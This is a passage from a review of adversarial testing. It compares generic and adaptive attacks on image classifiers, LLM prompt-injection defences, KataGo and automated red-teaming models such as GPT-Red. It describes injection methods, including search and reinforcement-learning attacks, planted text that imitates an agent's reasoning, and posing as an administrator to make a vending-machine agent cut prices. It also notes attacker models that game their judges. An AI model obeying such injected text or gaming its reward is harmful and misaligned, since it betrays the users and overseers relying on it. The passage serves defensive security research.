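Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence, so their 0.16% is not directly comparable. Still, generic random search achieved most of the same drop in accuracy. Croce and colleagues call the extra restarts a simple adaptive attack, because they chose this method after seeing random search beat the gradient attacks on this model. But they did not have to change the algorithm or understand why the gradients failed.

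They then added a check based on this observation to AutoAttack, which now prints a warning whenever random search lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached. When they published the ranking, k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry with a warning.

RobustBench, however, excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs on each image. These features closely match the three ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences require time-consuming attacks tailored to each case. The fixed test is therefore reliable partly because the organisers exclude the defences most likely to defeat it.

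### Can a program do the tailoring?

AutoAttack does not adapt to a defence, so its success does not refute the claim that adaptive attacks are hard to automate. Language models offer a more direct test because they can read a paper, write an attack and revise it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 implementations of image defences from research projects and 24 from an online course, where the teachers had rewritten known defences to make them easy to analyse. To succeed, an AI agent had to alter 1,000 images within a set limit so that the classifier's accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on the original images.

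Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the research defences, the highest rate of any agent, and 54% of the course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 75%, but broke only 13% of the research defences.

Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four steps, so they could see where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 research defences:

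| Step | Defences on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Use the gradient for a one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend this to an attack with many steps | 11 |

It therefore failed on 20 defences before it began looking for a weakness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Hidden gradients caused some of the later failures. When an agent could follow the gradient but doing so did not break the defence, it never found the right fix.

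More knowledge did not necessarily help an agent. Reading the paper that described a defence did not improve results, and even seeing a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. The four steps, which copy how human experts work, did help, and general-purpose coding agents without them broke none of the defences.

A few months later, in the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, broke 30% and 79% alone. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. *Claudini*, whose agents wrote better attack algorithms than people had published, argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. The claim from 2020 was too strong,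 at least for defences with clean code. But the agents succeed by writing a separate attack for each defence, which supports the view that no fixed attack works against all of them.

### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models repeated much of this history. Their developers usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a generic algorithm such as greedy coordinate gradient on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of them again, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work:

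| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark out trusted text or repeat the user's request | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction that discourages harmful replies | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
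| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model in a similar way | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to filter text | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Uses a similar filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
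| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

In the search attack, a language model writes new versions of the attack text, another model scores the results from 1 to 10, and the most promising versions go back to the first model to be improved. The search can query the target at most 800 times. In the reinforcement learning attack, the scores are also used to update the parameters of the model that writes the texts. Nasr and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for each defence and gave this model the part of the paper that explained that defence. They used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.

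The algorithms were thus mostly general, and much of the tailoring consisted of giving them information about the defence. MELON, for example, is meant to protect AI agents that read emails or files and take actions such as sending messages. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an instruction in the material the agent read. Without any description of this mechanism, the search succeeded in 76% of cases, although MELON had almost always stopped the standard fixed attack on some models. When Nasr and colleagues provided a description, the search soon found texts that triggered the harmful action only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

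The fixed attacks were a very weak test. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a standard injected text from the AgentDojo test suite never worked, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless filter added to this model would have appeared to give perfect protection if a developer had tested it with only the fixed attack.

The success rate also depends on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47 to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. The figures above 90% come mostly from other models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figures, but did not test this.

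Researchers have since tried to package adaptive attacks so that other teams can run them. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve injected texts over several rounds, and compares its results with those of four earlier adaptive attacks given the same budget. Against DataFilter, it succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier attack. Against Progent, a stronger defence, the figures were 7.7% and 5.1%. Against another, DRIFT, AutoDojo was not the best attack. Part of its advantage comes from starting with texts that two of the earlier attacks produced.

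A packaged attack becomes generic when someone runs it unchanged on a new target. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for AI agents, describes running AutoDojo this way on an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model. The attack worked little better than the original fixed attacks, so the developers left it out of their reported adaptive tests. This was more cautious than counting the result as evidence of safety, since an attack tailored to this agent might have done better.

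### People and search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text to plant in material that an AI agent would read. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defence was in place. The contestants and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios, each combining a defence with a particular model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one.

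The 100% combines the results of hundreds of people, while the program had one run per scenario. If the program had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, five independent runs on a scenario would include at least one success 99.7% of the time. If it always succeeded in 20 scenarios and never in the other nine, more runs would not help. Nasr and colleagues found large differences between runs, which suggests that more runs would close at least part of the gap.

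Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the program, and the other two did worse than the program. But contestants could choose how much effort to put into each scenario, so this isn't an even comparison either. People seemed to need fewer tries. The best contestant succeeded with as few as 50 queries, whereas the program took up to 800.

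The share of submissions that succeeded is an even worse measure. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, though the filter almost certainly didn't make the model easier to attack. Shorter texts scored more points, so contestants who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it. Differences in skill and persistence between the people who tried each setup could also produce the gap.

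### Which defences the researchers attacked

A list of broken defences is informative about other defences only if the researchers did not pick easy targets. Athalye and colleagues came closest to avoiding this problem, since they took every defence presented at one conference with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every result. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers but could include only defences from the 46 whose code they got to work.

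Nasr and colleagues left out an important type of defence, in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, injected text cannot change what such an agent does, so they saw little point in running the attack. The high success rates therefore apply to defences that try to make a model recognise or resist bad instructions, not to those that limit what it can do after reading them. Defences of the omitted type suit only some tasks, however, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next.

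Publication may add another bias. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking one defence as a contribution in itself, so attack papers tend to report breaking many at once. A researcher who fails to break a defence has even less to publish.

Differences in effort are harder to correct for. None of these papers compares the hours that developers and attackers spent on a defence. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how much effort it would take to break. This makes sense for security, but it does little to help a tester decide whether to spend a week studying a defence or running a standard attack.

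A second attack does not always lower a defence's measured accuracy by much, as adversarial training for image classifiers shows. Mądry and colleagues published a robust accuracy of 47.04% for their CIFAR-10 model. Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients to exploit in it, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 44.04%. Adding another standard attack to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the top three models on RobustBench by at most 0.06 points. Without hidden gradients, a well-run standard attack seems to leave much less for other attacks to find, at least among small changes to pixels.

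## Contests and field reports: people against automated search

People can't adjust pixels as well as gradient descent can, but they can hold a conversation, notice an odd reply and change their approach. Contests and professional red teams show what people find using whatever knowledge they have. This evidence is messier than an ablation because participants usually choose their own methods and decide when to give up, but many of the targets are closer to the systems people use.

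### Conversations that got past tested defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model through an ordinary chat window. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one without seeing each other's work. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including greedy coordinate gradient, with default settings. The last column counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded:

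| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' tests) | – |

CYGNET is a closed product, so the researchers did not run the automated attacks on it themselves.

The human testers could send as many messages as they liked, while every automated attack had to succeed with one. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. People succeeded with a single message on only about 6% of requests, averaged over the four defences, which is close to the best automated attack's success rate on two of them. They had no reason to limit themselves to one message, and could probably have beaten 6% if they had tried. Still, much of the gap between people and automated attacks may come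 from people being allowed a conversation rather than from their being human. An automated attack that also holds conversations would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues left out the obvious candidate, Crescendo, because its code was not yet available.

Two of the six automated attacks had more access than the human testers. They used the model's parameters, whereas the testers saw only its replies, although they could choose between three levels of randomness. Judging was also stricter for the human jailbreaks. After a human reviewer approved each one, it also had to pass a check by GPT-4o, which rejected 6 to 12% of them. Costs are harder to compare. A successful conversation took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and one tester's attempts at all 240 requests could take up to 120 hours per defence. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude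 more than the automated attacks.

The testers also learned about each defence while attacking it. Several noticed that certain words made the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish, which usually made the rest of the conversation useless, so they found ways to avoid those words. One tester had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found that it hardly ever worked against latent adversarial training, and developed another. This is similar to how researchers design adaptive attacks, except that the testers learned from the model's replies instead of its code.

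But general skill at jailbreaking had limits. In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model that developers had trained to forget it. They got answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined, but succeeded less often than on the HarmBench requests, even though they had more time. None had technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect it would have helped.

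Automated attacks have improved since then. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against circuit breakers. In their contest, however, people as a group still did better than a single run of a search program, succeeding in 100% of scenarios compared with 69%.

### Crucible: scripts against typing

Data from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems, seem to favour automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the site. In most challenges, the user tries to extract a secret from a chatbot or from the software around it, so what counts as success is fairly clear.

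The researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one session. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 sessions where they automated at least some attempts, and in 47.6% of the more than 6,000 where they typed every attempt. But automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, that difference would raise the chance of at least one success from 8% to 99%. The number of attempts could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the scripts' prompts were somewhat worse than the ones people typed.

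Mulla and colleagues had to infer which sessions were automated, partly from the number of requests. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and used a classifier and language models for less obvious cases. Someone who lost interest after three messages counts as a manual failure, so the comparison between manual and automated sessions partly measures persistence.

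Users also chose their own method. Those who can write a script may know more about language models, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But few people bother to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was more common where typing had already failed, which would hide some of its benefit. Users who combined both methods succeeded in 63.1% of cases, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated, perhaps because many of the first group switched after getting stuck. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with the ideas and use programs to try out the variations. This may be good advice, but their success rates do not show that it works better than automation alone.

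They conclude that automation does best on challenges that require systematic exploration or pattern matching, and that people sometimes have an advantage, especially in speed, where the solution takes a creative idea. Automated users did have the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall gap isn't just a result of their choosing easier ones. The differences between types of challenge are much less certain, because so few people automated each one:

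| Challenge | What the user must do | Users who automated (approximate) | Success with automation | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | Get protected text out of a chatbot | 40 | 95% | 84% |
| puppeteer3 | Make a model output a set phrase | 33 | 72% | 52% |
| turtle | Make an agent run forbidden commands | 4 | 75% | 8% |
| extractor | Get protected knowledge out of a model | 15 | 27% | 33% |
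| librarian | Reach protected data in a database | 4 | 25% | 41% |
| popcorn | Reach protected data in another database | 22 | 50% | 0% |

Librarian and popcorn are the same type of challenge, but their results conflict. Only about four people automated librarian, and only about four tried popcorn entirely by hand. The timing results are doubtful too. The paper compares how long manual and automated users took to solve popcorn, but its table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

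Even a clear advantage for automation would not show an advantage for generic search, because automated attacks can also rely on knowledge of the target. One popcorn user sent 614 variations of a database request before one of them worked, and that one misspelled the name of the protected table. The script's author chose to vary database commands and table names, which makes sense only for this sort of target. On a different challenge, a person typing by hand succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game. Both users had an idea about the target, and the first used a program to try hundreds of variations of it.

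### The 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text to plant in an email, a file or a web page that an AI agent would read while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

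The organisers gave contestants more information than most real attackers would have. Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point where the agent took over, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. They did not know which of the 13 models they were attacking, because the organisers replaced the names with random ones.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37.

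A few skilled people strongly influenced the results. One attack worked, with only minor changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant wrote all 63 versions of it. If that person had not signed up, the contest might have missed the attack. Successes on each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so contestants had not run out of attacks when the contest ended. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted reworded versions of an old attack as new.

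Dziemian and colleagues then tried a selection of successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus had success rates of 44 to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Testers who lack access to a well-defended target and develop their attacks on an easier model may therefore find many failures but learn little about the target.

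The contest did not include an automated entrant, though researchers have tested an automated red-teamer called GPT-Red on the same challenge.

### What Microsoft's red team looks for

Contest organisers decide in advance what counts as a failure, but a company's red team has to work this out for each product. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's team starts with the harm a product could cause in use, then works backwards to the ways it might come about. A language model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

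The team also uses its knowledge of the product to decide which tests to skip. For example, a large model may follow instructions hidden in an unusual encoding, but there is little point in trying this on a small model that cannot read it. Some of the team's tests involve no attacker. Team members have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They have also checked an image generator for gender bias by requesting 50 pictures for each description of an everyday scene and labelling the people by hand.

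Bullwinkel and colleagues expect simple methods to work when they play an attacker. One model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. They say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient attacks, and sometimes better. Gradient attacks also take a lot of computation, need full access to the model, and ignore the rest of the product. In a video-processing application, the weak point was an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. A search over prompts would not have found it, but a routine scan for outdated software might have, so the team's knowledge mattered mainly because it led them to look beyond the model.

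The team also uses automation because it has too many products to test by hand. PyRIT, its open-source toolkit, generates variations of prompts, runs published attacks and scores the replies. The team does not trust language models to judge results in specialised subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, so it asks experts to do it.

This is useful advice from people with a lot of practice, but they give no success rates or comparison group. If a team mostly tries simple attacks, most of the failures it finds will be ones that simple attacks can cause. Nobody knows how many others it missed, and the team selected the five cases it describes. Real attackers' preference for simple methods is a good reason to test those first, but it does not show that a more elaborate search would have found nothing more.

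In a better test, two teams would have the same products, access and hours, but only one would be told how people use each product. Without such a comparison, the report cannot show how much the team's knowledge of context adds.

### The losing pattern in Go

The game of Go provides the clearest case in which an automated search found something that experts had overlooked. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in 2022, played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

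1. The adversary started with a randomly initialised neural network and played games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When planning a move, it used KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply.
3. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it.
4. Once it won often enough, it faced a later version of KataGo or one that looked further ahead.

The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo used little or no look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and ran the search again. The second adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture.

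The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

The search drew on a good deal of information about KataGo. It could query KataGo's network without limit, though it could not see the parameters or compute gradients through them. It used KataGo's training method and hand-designed features, and trained against earlier versions of KataGo. The researchers' rule against early passing steered it away from the first trick. They also had reason to believe that blind spots existed, because one of them had constructed a position that a person can easily win as black, but that KataGo lost as black 40% of the time when playing itself.

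Wang and colleagues learned that KataGo misjudges rings only after the adversary had exploited the weakness, and the search also started without that information. Experts knew of other weaknesses in Go programs, such as misjudging long chases across the board, and KataGo's developer had added special code to deal with some of them. But rings are rare in normal games, so people who study those games have few chances to notice the problem. The researchers also tried several simple hand-written strategies, such as playing around the edge of the board, but none worked well against the version that could no longer pass early.

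Go suits this kind of search unusually well. The rules determine who won, so there is no judge to fool, and the adversary could play as many games as the researchers' computing budget allowed. Even so, training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A search for dangerous medical advice would have no perfect judge, and each attempt would take more resources to test.

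People then learned the ring attack from the adversary. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and won 14 out of 15 against the best program available on a popular Go server, and also won after giving the program nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. The attack also seems to have worked better against other programs when people used it. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it kept predicting that they would reply like KataGo. People have beaten both with the ring attack, presumably because they understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent.

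Understanding the weakness did not make it easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. These are the adversaries' win rates when the defended program examined about 65,000 positions per move:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions, many of them written by hand | 56% |
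| Nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defended programs had become good at beating the adversaries they had trained against. The new adversaries beat them with rings of a different size or with different stones inside, changes that make little difference to a human player.

Most of these adversaries began as copies of an earlier one that already used the ring attack. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues also started two searches from a version of that adversary saved before it learned to build rings. One search rediscovered the ring. The other found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then loses the game. The resulting adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

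## Automated red-teamers: narrow goals, broad training and diversity

The adversary that beat KataGo began as a random neural network and had to learn Go from scratch. A language model that attacks other language models starts with far more knowledge. Its training text includes published jailbreaks, accounts of fraud, software manuals and office email, so it can make a plausible first attempt on almost any target without a gradient or a score to follow. It can also run unchanged on a different target, so testers can use it like a generic search, even though its proposals draw on a great deal of knowledge about people and software.

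That knowledge is broad, but it may not include what a tester needs to know about a particular target. Developers have tried to add to it by training the attacker to succeed or by giving it a library of lessons from earlier attacks. Both can raise success rates, but training can also make an attacker repeat itself.

### Why one reward leads to one attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one language model, the attacker, write prompts for another and used a classifier to find the offensive replies. In one version, they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Attackers trained this way often succeed, but they tend to send nearly the same prompt repeatedly.

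The reward itself explains why. Let π be the attacker's probability distribution over prompts and *R(p)* the average reward for prompt *p*. Then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi}\left[R(p)\right] = \max_{p} R(p)$$

so an attacker that always sends the single best prompt does at least as well as one that mixes several. Suppose it knows ten attacks that work 80% of the time and one that works 90% of the time. Using all eleven equally often gives an average of 81%, while using only the best gives 90%. Even if they all worked equally well, training would tend to settle on whichever the attacker found first, because each success makes it try that attack more often and the others less. A developer would then learn about one weakness out of eleven.

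*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) counters this with an archive that has one slot for each combination of harm type and attack style. A language model rewrites old prompts to fit a chosen slot, and a new prompt replaces the one already there only if it works better. Attacks compete only within their slot, so one strong attack cannot replace all the others. But people have to choose the types in advance, which limits what we can conclude from a full archive.

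Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write the goals instead. Each goal came with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. If the goal was to make a chatbot urge its user to exercise, the question was whether the reply did so. The attacker received one goal at a time and made several attempts in a row. Its reward was a product of four factors:

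$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The first factor is the judge's score. The second applies only to the first attempt and rewards it for staying close to the example. The third rewards each later attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. To measure style alone, the researchers represented each prompt as a list of numbers and removed the part that reflects its goal. The last factor penalises long prompts, since an attacker can easily appear more varied by adding irrelevant text. Because the factors multiply, the attacker cannot neglect one and make up for it with the others.

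They tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean that the attacks differ more from each other:

| Attacker | Variety overall | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on a general harm score only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| The same, with a penalty for repeating earlier prompts | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Trained with generated goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
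| The same, rewarded for varying its attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for varying their style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker trained on one general score lost almost all variety, and generated goals restored some of it with little loss of success. But these success rates count any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The attacker in the fourth row succeeded only 15% of the time when judged by the goal-specific questions, and those in the last two rows only 3%. They had mostly learned to elicit whichever flagged content was easiest to get.

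The moderation tool doesn't help with prompt injection, where a reply in French may be right for one user and a sign of an attack for another. In the prompt injection experiment, Beutel and colleagues used only the goal-specific questions, so the attacker could not earn a reward by ignoring its goal. Training raised the success rate from 2% to 32–42%, while overall variety stayed at 0.20 or above, compared with 0.23 for the untrained model. Defining failure precisely for each goal seems to protect against collapse better than adding a variety bonus to a vague definition, though the two tasks differ in other ways and results varied a lot between training runs.

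### GPT-Red: training against many defenders

OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from the company's GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. They trained the attacker by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve together:

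1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plant text, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. The attacker writes drafts, tries them on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
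5. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Writing enough realistic tasks by hand would have taken too long, so the team converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in ordinary skills, such as browsing the web, reading email and calendars, calling software functions and writing code. The supply of red-teaming tasks therefore grows as OpenAI trains its models in more skills. In each converted task, the attacker may edit a single tool response or a few unprotected files.

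The attacker can learn a lot about a defender within a single task. In one experiment, an untrained attacker that could read the result of each try before writing the next succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent tries. The gap grew with the number of tries. This knowledge is specific to the target, but nobody has to supply it in advance.

Early training runs used only one defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When the team trained an attacker without updating the defender, it learned mainly to beat that defender and did worse against others. A single defender narrows the attacker's range just as a single reward does, because the attacker needs only one attack that works.

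The team then trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders that did not change during training. Attacks that succeeded on one defender often failed on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This is plausible, but an attack can also fail on a second model because it depends on an accidental detail of the first. A stronger test would be to stop the attacker from querying the defender and check whether its attacks still differ from model to model.

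A third experiment compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Both had the same tools and tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. They could choose which task to attack and apply lessons from one to the next. Over three runs each, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. A tester with an easy target would therefore have gained little from the trained attacker, and a comparison on easy targets could make specialised training look useless.

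Some of GPT-Red's methods emerged only late in training. Early attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones planted text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated it as its own earlier reasoning. Other researchers independently discovered this type of attack at about the same time, so humans could find it too. Some attackers also exploited the scoring. One asked for a reply in Chinese when the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the automatic judge counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

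To compare GPT-Red with people, the team used scenarios from the 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Without any access to the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants, which suggests that a language model already has much useful knowledge before anyone trains it to attack. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. The contestants had not known which model they were attacking, so the gap between them and GPT-Red partly reflects GPT-Red's access to the defender. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is fairer because both models could test their attacks, and GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of test queries.

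GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The team had given GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation for practice, so this success relied on information about the target as well as training.

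Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The training set-up makes this likely, since the program sets the goal and the place for the attack, and GPT-Red only has to write something that works there. It does not need to check whether the product has an outdated component, like the one Microsoft's red team found in a video application.

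OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a later model. When the team repeated the challenge against GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the contestants' original attacks still worked, though the judge had wrongly scored one as a success. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

These are large improvements, but GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, the same attacker that then tested it. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could adapt to GPT-5.6 only by querying it. In Go, KataGo's defended versions also beat the adversaries they had trained against, then lost to new ones. The closest equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against it.

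The team held back some material from GPT-5.6's training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some sets of tasks and the whole field of agentic coding. In tests on this material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. These figures do not contradict the 4%, because the team had chosen many of the attacks for their strength, but they suggest that a determined attacker might achieve more than the 4% implies.

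### Goals the attacker has never seen

GPT-Red's tests used new scenarios, but the goals were often similar to those in training, such as stealing data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested whether an attacker can learn to pursue a different kind of goal from those in its training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, on 15 goals, most of which involved insults, threats, slurs or sexual content. They then tested it on six software-related goals, such as getting a model to write malware or recommend code packages that do not exist.

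For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for a judge. The attacker received one example and one disguise at a time. Because the larger model supplies this knowledge, a tester can give the attacker a new goal in plain words without first building a judge or collecting attacks.

The version that did best in validation raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on the unseen goals. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but most of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to its training goals. Another version, trained against a different target model, reached 38% on the unseen goals. Success on some unseen goals peaked early in training and then fell, while success on the training goals was still rising.

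The researchers had first trained separate attackers for single goals, using simple programs as judges. For malware, the program only checked whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which earned the reward without necessarily producing anything harmful. The attacker trained on many goals wrote more detailed requests and showed little of this behaviour. But that run also used a different judge, so the improvement may not be due to the wider range of goals.

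Training on many goals did not guarantee variety either. Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best of the trained models. An explicit reward for variety increased both variety and success on unseen goals with one combination of settings, but with another, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the difference and lacked the computing power to investigate it.

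### Keeping the lessons outside the model

An attacker can also improve by keeping notes, without any change to its parameters. Researchers can remove the notes to see how much they contribute.

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a library of four human-designed jailbreaking methods. A second agent searched the research literature, implemented eight more methods and tested them before adding them to the library. The attacker also recorded how well each method and combination had worked, and used this record when choosing what to try next.

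With the full library, the attacker succeeded on 82% of requests to Llama 3.1, compared with 75% using only the human-designed methods and 78% using only the methods the agent had added. Adding published attacks therefore helped, but either set of methods worked nearly as well alone. The record of past results had a bigger effect. On GPT-4o, it raised the attacker's success rate from 43% to 69% and reduced the number of queries needed.

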